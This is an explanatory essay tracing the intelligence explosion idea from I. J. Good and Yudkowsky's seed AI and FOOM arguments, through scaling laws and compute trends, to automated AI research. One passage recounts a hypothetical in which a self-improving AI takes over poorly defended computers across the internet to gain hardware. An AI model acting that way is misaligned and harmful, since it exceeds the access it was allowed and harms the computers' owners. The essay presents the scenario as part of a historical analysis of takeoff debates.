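# How the intelligence explosion was recast around compute and automated AI research

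## What did the intelligence explosion mean before deep learning?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI systems, making AI progress faster and faster. The idea dates from the 1960s. For about half a century, most people who took it seriously pictured a single program that rewrites its own code. Later writers mostly picture AI systems that do the research to develop their successors, which also requires a great deal of computing hardware. Both pictures rest on recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in an AI's ability helps to produce the next. Forethought's recent *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even when humans still do almost all of the work, but older writers used it much more narrowly.

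The argument begins with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would end up far behind.

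This argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. It leaves open how large each improvement would be, how long a round of design would take, and whether the rounds would get harder as the machines got better. It also starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, which people would first have to build.

### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at a small American nonprofit then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to work out how an intelligence explosion might start. He proposed a "seed AI", an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code, the instructions that programmers write and computers carry out. Yudkowsky (2000) gave this definition in a notice for the Foresight Institute announcing *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long paper he presented as a guide to building one.

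Yudkowsky (2002) developed the idea at length in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Human programmers would first build a seed AI, a crude but complete mind made from many specialised, interdependent parts. He expected this to be very hard, and he warned that self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI", since a program with no intelligence has none to apply to itself. At first, the seed AI would do little more than an optimizing compiler, which makes a program run faster without changing what it computes. Later it might tune small components of itself against simple measures supplied by its programmers. Later still it might invent new algorithms for its own use, though not necessarily better ones than the programmers could write. Through all these stages, most progress would come from the programmers. The explosion would begin only when the AI's own improvements kept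 making further improvements possible without the programmers' help.

The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, describes a cruder version that is close to what he had warned against. In it, the program starts with minimal intelligence and reaches human level and beyond "without human intervention".

The seed AI was to be designed by hand to a degree that now looks strange. In *Milestones for GISAI*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2001) set the first goals for building one: get the parts working in isolation, then get them to produce one "choreographed" thought together, with every step worked out by the designers in advance. On his website he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", so the better guide to his mature view is a series of blog posts he wrote in late 2008 during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

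The post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the loop with an example. Suppose someone asks a capable AI for a chess program. The AI writes one using what it knows about chess and programming, and is itself unchanged. Now suppose the request is for a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, where X is the algorithm the AI's own memory runs on. The AI inspects X, designs a better algorithm, X+1, and swaps it into its own code. With a better memory, it is now a slightly better programmer than the one that wrote X+1. It then redesigns another component, or its memory again, and each improvement makes it better at the next redesign.

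Some of his readers answered that humanity already does this, since science makes further science easier and farming fed more inventors. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the point, because human knowledge has accumulated for millennia while the brains that produce it have stayed much the same. In 2002 he had called this weak self-improvement, in which a constant improver works on a growing stock of knowledge. In strong self-improvement, the improver changes too. In a message on the milestones for seed AI, he counted ordinary learning as weak and, within the strong kind, distinguished deliberate changes to a mind's contents from deliberate changes to its source code.

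### Eurisko, the loop that stalled

One real program had already run a loop of roughly this kind. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, built Eurisko to make discoveries using heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look for good ideas. According to *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008), some of these heuristics suggested new ones and could operate on any heuristic, including themselves. For instance, the program moved from "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat put most of his conceptual effort into a notation in which heuristics could alter one another without always breaking. Eurisko designed fleets for the war game Traveller and became champion without having fought a human before. Lenat also applied it to computer chip design.

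Then the program's progress stalled, as each round of changes it made to itself led to fewer new ones. Lenat pruned the heuristics by hand, but even then he could not get it any further.

Yudkowsky argued that Eurisko could modify all of its own machinery but had no insight to guide the changes. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Eurisko's modifications came from blind variation or simple rules, and this kind of search soon runs out of improvements it can find.

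Lenat drew another lesson. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a critic told Yudkowsky that Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and that progress now depended on collecting a very large number of small pieces of knowledge. Lenat went on to do this in Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong", and cited Cyc's poor progress as evidence. Lenat and Yudkowsky disagreed about which kind of knowledge Eurisko lacked, but neither explanation involved computing power.

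Eurisko is weak evidence for any general lesson, because it was a single program and its inventor took part in its work. Yudkowsky himself noted in 2002 that its results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, and that later AI projects had hardly reused its design. A forum post, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), complained that nobody, to its author's knowledge, had seriously tried to confirm Eurisko's results.

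### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago from layers of uranium and graphite, to explain how a loop could stall in one program and explode in another. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The average number of new fissions that each fission causes is called k. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and the 57th layer. On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place and the control rods far enough out, k was 1.0006. The neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, and Fermi ran the reactor for 28 minutes, so the intensity grew by a factor of about 16,000. If k had been 0.9994, the intensity would have levelled off.

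The arithmetic carries over to a self-improving program if one supposes that each improvement makes k further improvements of the same size possible. A single improvement then leads to k more in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), as long as k is below 1.

At k = 0.5 the total is 2, so the loop doubles the original gain. At k = 0.9 it is 10, at 0.99 it is 100, and at Fermi's 0.9994 it would be nearly 1,700, which is still finite. At k = 1 each round adds as much as the last, so the total grows without limit at a steady pace. The growth becomes an explosion only when k is above 1, because each round then adds more than the one before.

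Yudkowsky's example of a loop below the threshold is an optimizing compiler run on itself. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the extra speed leaves time to find a few more savings. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and approaches a limit of 25%. The formula gives the same limit at k = 0.2, since 20% times 1/(1 − 0.2) is 25%.

He acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, because a reactor repeats the same event, whereas nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each improvement has to be new. For a program, k is at best an average, and it can change. For example, if k started at 1.5 and fell by 0.3 each round as the easy ideas ran out, successive rounds would bring 1, 1.5, 1.8, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.3 improvements, then none. The first two rounds of growth would look like the start of an explosion, but the loop would stop after about seven improvements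 in total.

### Flatline or FOOM

Yudkowsky nevertheless expected a mature seed AI to go well past the threshold. He compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An owner who spends the interest of $10 a year has collected $30 after three years, and the total grows linearly, as y = m·t, where m is the yearly payment. If the owner uses each payment to buy more bonds, growth depends on the amount already held, so dy/dt = m·y, where m is now the interest rate, and the total grows exponentially, as e^(m·t). Yudkowsky thought that connecting a mind's output to its own design would change the curve in the same way, but through a longer and more irregular chain of effects. Such a chain "should either flatline or blow up". He called the second outcome FOOM, meaning that within weeks or hours one AI becomes far more intelligent than anything else around. The transition from AI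 that can do a modest share of human cognitive work to AI that can do all of it and more is now usually called takeoff, and FOOM is its fast, or "hard", form. A gentle takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect one.

His evidence came from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and there is no sign that getting from apes to people took a thousand times as much natural selection. So returns to better brain design did not collapse up to the human level, even under a blind search, and he saw no reason an intelligent search would do worse.

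Hanson replied in the same debate that the comparison with chimpanzees was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns, and that designers in any field make the easiest improvements first. Economies are also full of feedback loops, which speed up growth somewhat without causing an explosion. Better transport, for example, widens markets, wider markets allow more specialised firms, and some of those firms improve transport. He compared the forecast of an intelligence explosion to the "hockey-stick" sales projections of dot-com start-ups, because a model that permits an explosion is easy to write down but is little evidence that one will happen.

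A reader of the next post made a simpler complaint about the bond equation, correctly pointing out that m can take any value and that no line in the mathematics separates slow from fast. Yudkowsky's answer to such doubts was that the pace humans can follow is a narrow band in a very wide range, so an AI would probably fall above or below it. This argument holds only to the extent that we are ignorant about k. He said he did not think anyone could solve such equations for a real AI. His later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes Anders Sandberg's finding, from a 2010 survey of models of technological speedup, that models of how an intelligence explosion could occur were notably lacking.

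### Hardware in waiting

Yudkowsky thought the world had too much hardware. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make its planned changes, so its progress is practically flat. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or simply rents a bigger cloud. Suppose ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times faster. The fifty years shrink to five, and every later improvement to the code applies to ten thousand times as much hardware. In the nuclear analogy, this is like adding more uranium, which may raise k from below 1 to above it.

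This stock of computing power, which exists before anyone knows how to use it for thinking, is called a hardware overhang. Yudkowsky saw one in ordinary chips as well. A 2008 processor ran two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. He suspected that a good enough design could run a mind of roughly human ability on a desktop computer, maybe even one from 1996, though he called this "a very rough eyeball estimate". He had changed his mind since 2002, when he wrote that the raw computing power of a brain was enormously greater than that of any existing supercomputer.

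The belief in an overhang implied that a small group with the right theory could leap ahead of everyone else, since the machines were already there and only the theory was missing. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky expected programmers with insight into intelligence to gain discontinuous advantages of this kind. The sharpest jump would come when the AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. Hanson doubted that such a powerful theory existed. He likened minds to cities, whose parts depend on one another so intricately that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole at once.

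Others doubted that software had so much room to improve. *Why AI may not foom* (2013), another forum post, points out that a program at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice before any further gains must come from better hardware. This limit is real for a fixed task, but nobody knew how far from it the first AI would be.

### Code and parameters

In all of this work, improving an AI meant editing its code. Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of the field, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity*, still listed self-modifying code among its keywords. According to LessWrong's entry on recursive self-improvement, neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than an AI designed to do so.

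One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected to this. The commenter guessed that a working AI's code would be fairly short and already well tuned, and that the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients that nobody, including the AI, could read or rearrange. Such an AI might build a better successor but still be unable to improve itself. Another reader replied that, for an AI, building a better successor is much the same as improving itself.

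Deep learning, which became the field's dominant approach in the 2010s, works much as that commenter guessed. It uses neural networks, programs in which many layers of simple units multiply the numbers they receive by adjustable weights, add up the products and pass on the result. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. They are set in a training run rather than written by programmers. During the run, a computer feeds the network training data, such as a huge collection of text with the next word hidden, measures the error in each prediction, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

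Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each fragment of training text, so a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less training compute. If a new method produces an equally good model for 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, efficiency has doubled. This is the closest equivalent in deep learning to replacing X with X+1, but a better training method doesn't improve an existing model until someone does another training run.

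## Why did the success of scale challenge an explosion driven by insight?

During the 2010s, AI improved largely because researchers kept making training runs bigger. This fit poorly with the older picture of an intelligence explosion, in which a program, or a small group of programmers, leaps ahead by understanding intelligence better than anyone else. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to earn rewards, made the best-known case for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019).

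### The bitter lesson

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He says most AI researchers have worked as though the computation available to them were fixed. If it were, almost the only way to improve a program would be to add human knowledge to it, such as principles of chess strategy. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. Researchers could in principle both add knowledge and use more computation, but the two compete for their time, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

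His cases come from four fields. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting special features of Go, but the programs that finally succeeded combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical systems that did much more computation won a 1970s competition against systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but have since replaced these with neural networks that learn from images.

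Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping and even hinders progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning, the two methods he thinks can use any amount of computation.

Sutton generalises from examples he picked himself, and the vision example supports his claim less clearly than the others. As he notes, modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image. Convolution is a human idea about images, though a very general one.

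### Thinking is not enough

Yudkowsky's seed AI needed only to know how to design a better mind, because it could then rewrite itself. If capability comes from large training runs, that knowledge is not enough. An AI that thinks of a better way to train its successor needs chips to test the idea, because many promising ideas fail. If the tests go well, it needs many more chips, a large body of data and some months for the full run.

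The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. It also finds that the length of training runs for leading language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than its designers would still have to wait for a run to finish, unless it found a method that needed a much shorter run.

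An AI could start with the chips that already exist, which is why the hardware overhang mattered so much to Yudkowsky. But there is less idle hardware to take over when the best chips are already being used for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general case against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of another input, such as data, human labour or compute.

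### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) was the first widely known measurement of this growth. It estimated the compute behind well-known results since 2012 and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold rise.

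The trend broke down almost as soon as OpenAI published it. A forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, pointed out that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when doubling every 3.4 months would have produced about ten doublings. Growth then resumed at a slower rate. Epoch AI now estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months. For AI models in general, it finds that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

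Cheaper computation, Sutton's premise, explains only a small part of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5 times a year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2 times a year, close to the observed rate. If companies had kept their spending constant, a fivefold increase would have taken four years instead of one.

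So the growth depends mostly on companies' willingness to pay, and spending cannot rise this fast indefinitely. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by about 2.5 times a year, half as fast as the computing power used in the largest training runs. The leading companies have outpaced the world's total because they use a modest share of it. Epoch AI argues that once their share is large, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the world makes, and that speeding up chip production would take dramatic economic changes.

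### What a doubling buys

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured what the extra compute achieves. A scaling law is a regular, measured relationship between a model's performance and its size, data and training compute. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each model's loss, a measure of its error on text it had not seen.

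A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%.

When the researchers used the best model size for each compute budget C, the loss followed a simple curve over a hundred-millionfold range of compute:

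L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05, where C₀ is a constant.

Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, a fall of 3.4%. A model with a loss of 2 would improve to 1.93, and the probability it typically gives the right token would rise from 13.5% to 14.5%. Halving the loss requires about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. If the law still held with compute growing fivefold a year, as it does today, the loss would fall by just under 8% a year and take almost nine years to halve.

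Kaplan and colleagues found that, with the number of parameters held fixed, they could vary a network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and only slightly affect the loss. This suggests that an AI would gain little by rearranging its own parts. But the experiments mostly tested variations on the Transformer, the design most large language models use, and could not rule out that a new design would do better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that different experimental set-ups give different slopes, so a scaling law is a local fit to data and not a theorem.

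### The need for data

Kaplan and colleagues also advised that, given ten times the compute, developers should make the model 5.5 times bigger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and trained most of the biggest models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. Developers normally reduce it over the course of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every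 run, however much text it covered. A loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss the same amount of text would give on a schedule of the right length, so extra parameters seemed a better use of compute than they were.

The DeepMind group then tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that had trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. This was a single comparison at large scale, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged, but Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher on nearly every other test.

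The result made data a much more serious constraint. Under the new rule, the optimal amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. If compute grows fivefold each year, text has to grow about 2.2 times a year, compared with about 1.5 times under the older rule. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs 216 trillion. A program with unlimited chips could therefore still run short of training data.

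Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, but the fit was poor. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early, and that the paper had rounded its numbers too coarsely. Their corrected version, for N parameters and D tokens, is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

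The constant is the loss that no model of this kind can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. For Chinchilla the sum is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.974. The two penalties are almost equal, which suggests the model is well balanced. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the exponents are so similar that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale and stays near 20.

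Doubling Chinchilla's compute would multiply N and D by about 1.4 each and lower the loss by only 0.9%, to 1.956, although the part of the loss that training can remove would shrink by 12%.

### Why small improvements might matter

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that the last small improvements in prediction are the most valuable. Gwern imagines a model learning to predict English one character at a time. Random guessing takes 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common cuts this to about 5, and learning to spell cuts it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, and further progress lowers the figure only slightly. In a sentence about someone called Janelle, a model that always picks the right pronoun beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. People need about 0.7 bits.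 On this view, most of what we call understanding lies in the small gap between a fluent model and a human reader.

Gwern drew the strong scaling hypothesis from this. It holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they need only train larger networks on more varied data for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, where researchers thought scale was important but expected to have to find the right algorithms piece by piece.

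The evidence was GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and was trained only to predict the next token of internet text. Nobody had designed it to do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams or pick up new tasks from a few examples, but it could do all of these. Gwern had previously found the argument from prediction unconvincing, because learning this way might have needed more text than exists or a completely different kind of network. GPT-3 made these worries less pressing, and in a 2022 follow-up Gwern wrote that "the curves have not bent".

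However, the curves measure loss, while a takeoff depends on what models can do. Gwern projected that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower its loss from 1.73 to 1.24, but did not know what the resulting model would be able to do and knew of no one who did. Developers have now passed that point with Grok 4, which was trained with about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. They could have used a scaling law to estimate how well such a model would predict text, but not whether it could do AI research.

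### Where insight still counted

The success of scale is compatible with insight still mattering. The methods that win in Sutton's essay, search and learning, are ideas that somebody had to work out. He ends by urging researchers to build in only "meta-methods", general procedures that can find the structure of the world, and says that the field should want "AI agents that can discover like we can". The bitter lesson counts against a program that tries to improve by adding hand-made knowledge to itself, but a program that discovered a better learning algorithm would fit the lesson well.

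Chinchilla shows how much a single idea can improve training. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000, and most of the reducible part comes from training on too little text. A better balance between model size and text would be enough to reach the same loss with about half of Gopher's compute, using 46 billion parameters and 920 billion tokens. But the researchers had to train hundreds of models to find this rule, and didn't reach it by thought alone.

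Over a longer period the gains are much larger. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700. That is an improvement of about 2.5 times a year, while training compute grew 5 times a year. They add that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, so the two rates may not be independent.

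GPT-3 was partly a product of insight. It used only about twice as much compute as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, and Gwern pointed out that Google and DeepMind had the money, chips and people to build it first. Gwern thought they lacked the belief that scaling would work. A small organisation did get ahead by knowing something its larger rivals doubted, much as Yudkowsky had expected. But the insight was that buying more compute was worthwhile, and anyone who learned this could do the same.

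### The AlphaGo Zero exchange

The success of simple methods also challenged Hanson's 2008 argument that minds need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts. He thought no single laboratory could race ahead, because it would depend on everyone else for both.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that DeepMind's new Go program counted against this. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used two neural networks and had learned partly from human experts' games. AlphaGo Zero used one network, had no hand-made features and learned only by playing against itself. It passed the best human players after three days and became the strongest version yet. DeepMind had built a better program by discarding the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky was also impressed that Go programs had gone in two years from never threatening a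 professional to being far beyond any human, which suggested to him that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

Hanson replied that computer science had always produced simple general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit straight lines to data far better than people do, and AlphaGo Zero was one more tool of this kind. He expected a system with abilities as broad as the whole economy's to still need a complex combination of many tools, so finding one more was little evidence either way. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, large, sudden innovations that greatly improved a system's performance would influence his view.

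Hanson had a point about Go, which has fixed rules and no hidden information, so a computer can generate as many practice games as training requires. GPT-3 is better evidence against him, because a single network handled many unrelated tasks without a separate part for each. His view that broad ability requires many hand-built components has fared badly since 2017.

But that does little to support the old route to an explosion. AlphaGo Zero needed only four specialised chips to play, but its training run, at the end of that 300,000-fold rise, took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP by OpenAI's estimate. People wrote the learning algorithm, and the program never changed it. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that Yudkowsky's early writing on recursive self-improvement had relied too much on a powerful abstraction and taken too little account of how messy it becomes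 in the real world. Yudkowsky said that events such as AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, had shifted his views a lot.

### Human text and experience

By 2025 many people were citing Sutton's essay as a reason to build ever larger language models, but Sutton was not convinced. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that these models use massive computation, but called them "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". They learn from human writing, which is limited. He expected systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to overtake language models, just as self-taught programs had overtaken programs built on expert knowledge.

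Patel suggested that a language model might be a good starting point for learning from experience, since it already gets some answers right and trial and error can build on those. He cited models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after this kind of training. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of a step, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He accepted that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then scale up, but said that in practice they get locked into relying on that knowledge and lose to people with more scalable methods.

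On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Reasoning models are language models given extensive further training by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. Trial and error therefore seems as powerful as Sutton believes, but developers got these gains by adding it to language models, as Patel proposed. Nobody has yet shown that a system trained without human text would do better.

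If experience replaces text as the main source of data, the constraint on an intelligence explosion will change but not disappear. A computer can produce experience in Go or mathematics as fast as its chips allow, but in biology or business an AI would have to act and then wait for the result.

Patel also asked what would happen to the bitter lesson once AI systems could do AI research. He argued that hand-crafted solutions have lost because the number of human researchers grows far more slowly than computation. If researchers were programs, their number would grow as fast as the supply of chips, and it might be worthwhile for millions of them to work out detailed solutions that people never had time for. Sutton first replied that AlphaZero had improved by using less outside knowledge. But he then called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that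 it might not hold for the next seventy years. If Patel is right, insight could again drive progress, but the number of chips would limit the amount of insight.

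## How did a program rewriting itself become AI doing AI research?

Patel's idea that the number of researchers could grow with the supply of chips is older than language models. The conference paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) treated an intelligence explosion as a question of how many AI workers the world's computers could run. Carl Shulman was then at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg was a researcher at Oxford.

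Shulman and Sandberg started from a forecast by several AI pioneers. It held that hardware more powerful than a brain would be cheap within a few decades and that the software to use it would follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the software prediction, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

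### An explosion made of copies

Their answer depends on whether hardware or software limits AI. Sandberg (2010) explained why in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post published the day after the talk. If hardware is the limit, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. It will fill the largest machines and leave little room for a second copy, so the explosion can at first grow only as fast as the hardware supply. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the missing ideas. Once they find those ideas, they can run many copies of the AI at once, so the explosion comes late and suddenly. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for an explosion that was both late and smooth.

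He leaned towards software as the limit on progress. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Progress seemed to depend on rare inventions, and on experiments that had to finish before anyone could plan the next. He wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand people working for ten, and the same presumably applies to copies of an AI.

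In Yudkowsky's account of a hardware overhang, spare computers made one mind faster, while in Shulman and Sandberg's they also ran copies of the AI as extra workers. Salamon (2011), from the same institute as Shulman, also listed the ease of copying software as one of four reasons AI design might speed up after the first human-level AI.

Deep learning has mostly supported the hardware side of this argument, since developers train their leading models on some of the largest clusters they can afford. But it no longer follows that few chips would be left for copies. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer that has just finished a training run has enough chips to run a great many copies of the result.

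### Weaker systems first

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, questioned in 2018 whether a sudden start was likely. He argued that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, and that a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an effect. By the same reasoning, an AI that improves itself slowly will come before one that does so quickly. He admitted that nuclear weapons were a big exception to the pattern.

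He defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with FOOM, since doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, and the world economy normally grows about 3%.

Yudkowsky had cited the small biological change from apes to people as a sign that abilities can increase suddenly. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would therefore already be doing valuable work.

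In a 2022 exchange, Christiano also rejected the idea that takeoff depends only on whether k, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, exceeds 1. He expected k to be above 1 well before takeoff, while progress was still slow by human standards. Growth can be slow even then because its speed also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. At k = 1.2, each round brings 20% more improvement than the last, so the amount per round doubles in just under four years if a round takes a year, and in just under four weeks if it takes a week.

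One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded in reply that they had probably confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as whatever allows people but not chimpanzees to do science. The colleague still expected those other thresholds to produce sudden jumps. Such a jump remains possible, but developers have handed research over to AI piece by piece, as Christiano expected.

### Research as a list of tasks

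Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case that an intelligence explosion needs no self-improving program. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that advances in AI will make it possible to automate any human task bit by bit. Since the parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, all of AI research can eventually be automated too. In slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he described research and development as "A bunch of tasks to automate".

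These tasks include inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. They are only loosely connected, and none of them requires an AI that can do everything. Drexler thought that combining them all in a single agent that rewrites itself would be harder, because "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents". It would also waste information. The developer of a self-driving car can pool the experience of the whole fleet, train a better driving system centrally and send it to every car, without any car having to modify itself.

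On this account, recursive improvement is "systemic, not internal" to any one program. Drexler had already distinguished it from the "classic" kind, in which an agent tries to become more intelligent, at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in 2018.

Drexler could point to researchers who, by 2017, had used reinforcement learning to search for better network designs and better rules for adjusting a network's parameters during training. People still had to define the range of options to search, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But he thought that even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas, and that waiting for full automation would distract people from the effects of partial automation.

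Drexler was right about the process but largely wrong about the products it would create. He imagined many specialised AI services, each doing its own task. Developers instead built general language models that write code, translate and answer medical questions, and he later acknowledged that this weakened his case against general systems. General models also strengthen the feedback loop in AI research, because if one model does most of the research tasks, a better model improves all of them at once.

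*Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2021) widened the task list from AI research to science as a whole. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when AI would become "transformative", or powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He described one kind of AI that would qualify, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. It could be one system or many, as long as together they automated all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky thus replaced Good's test, whether a machine outdoes the cleverest human at everything, with a test of what work gets done, regardless of how the system is built or whether it ever changes its own code.

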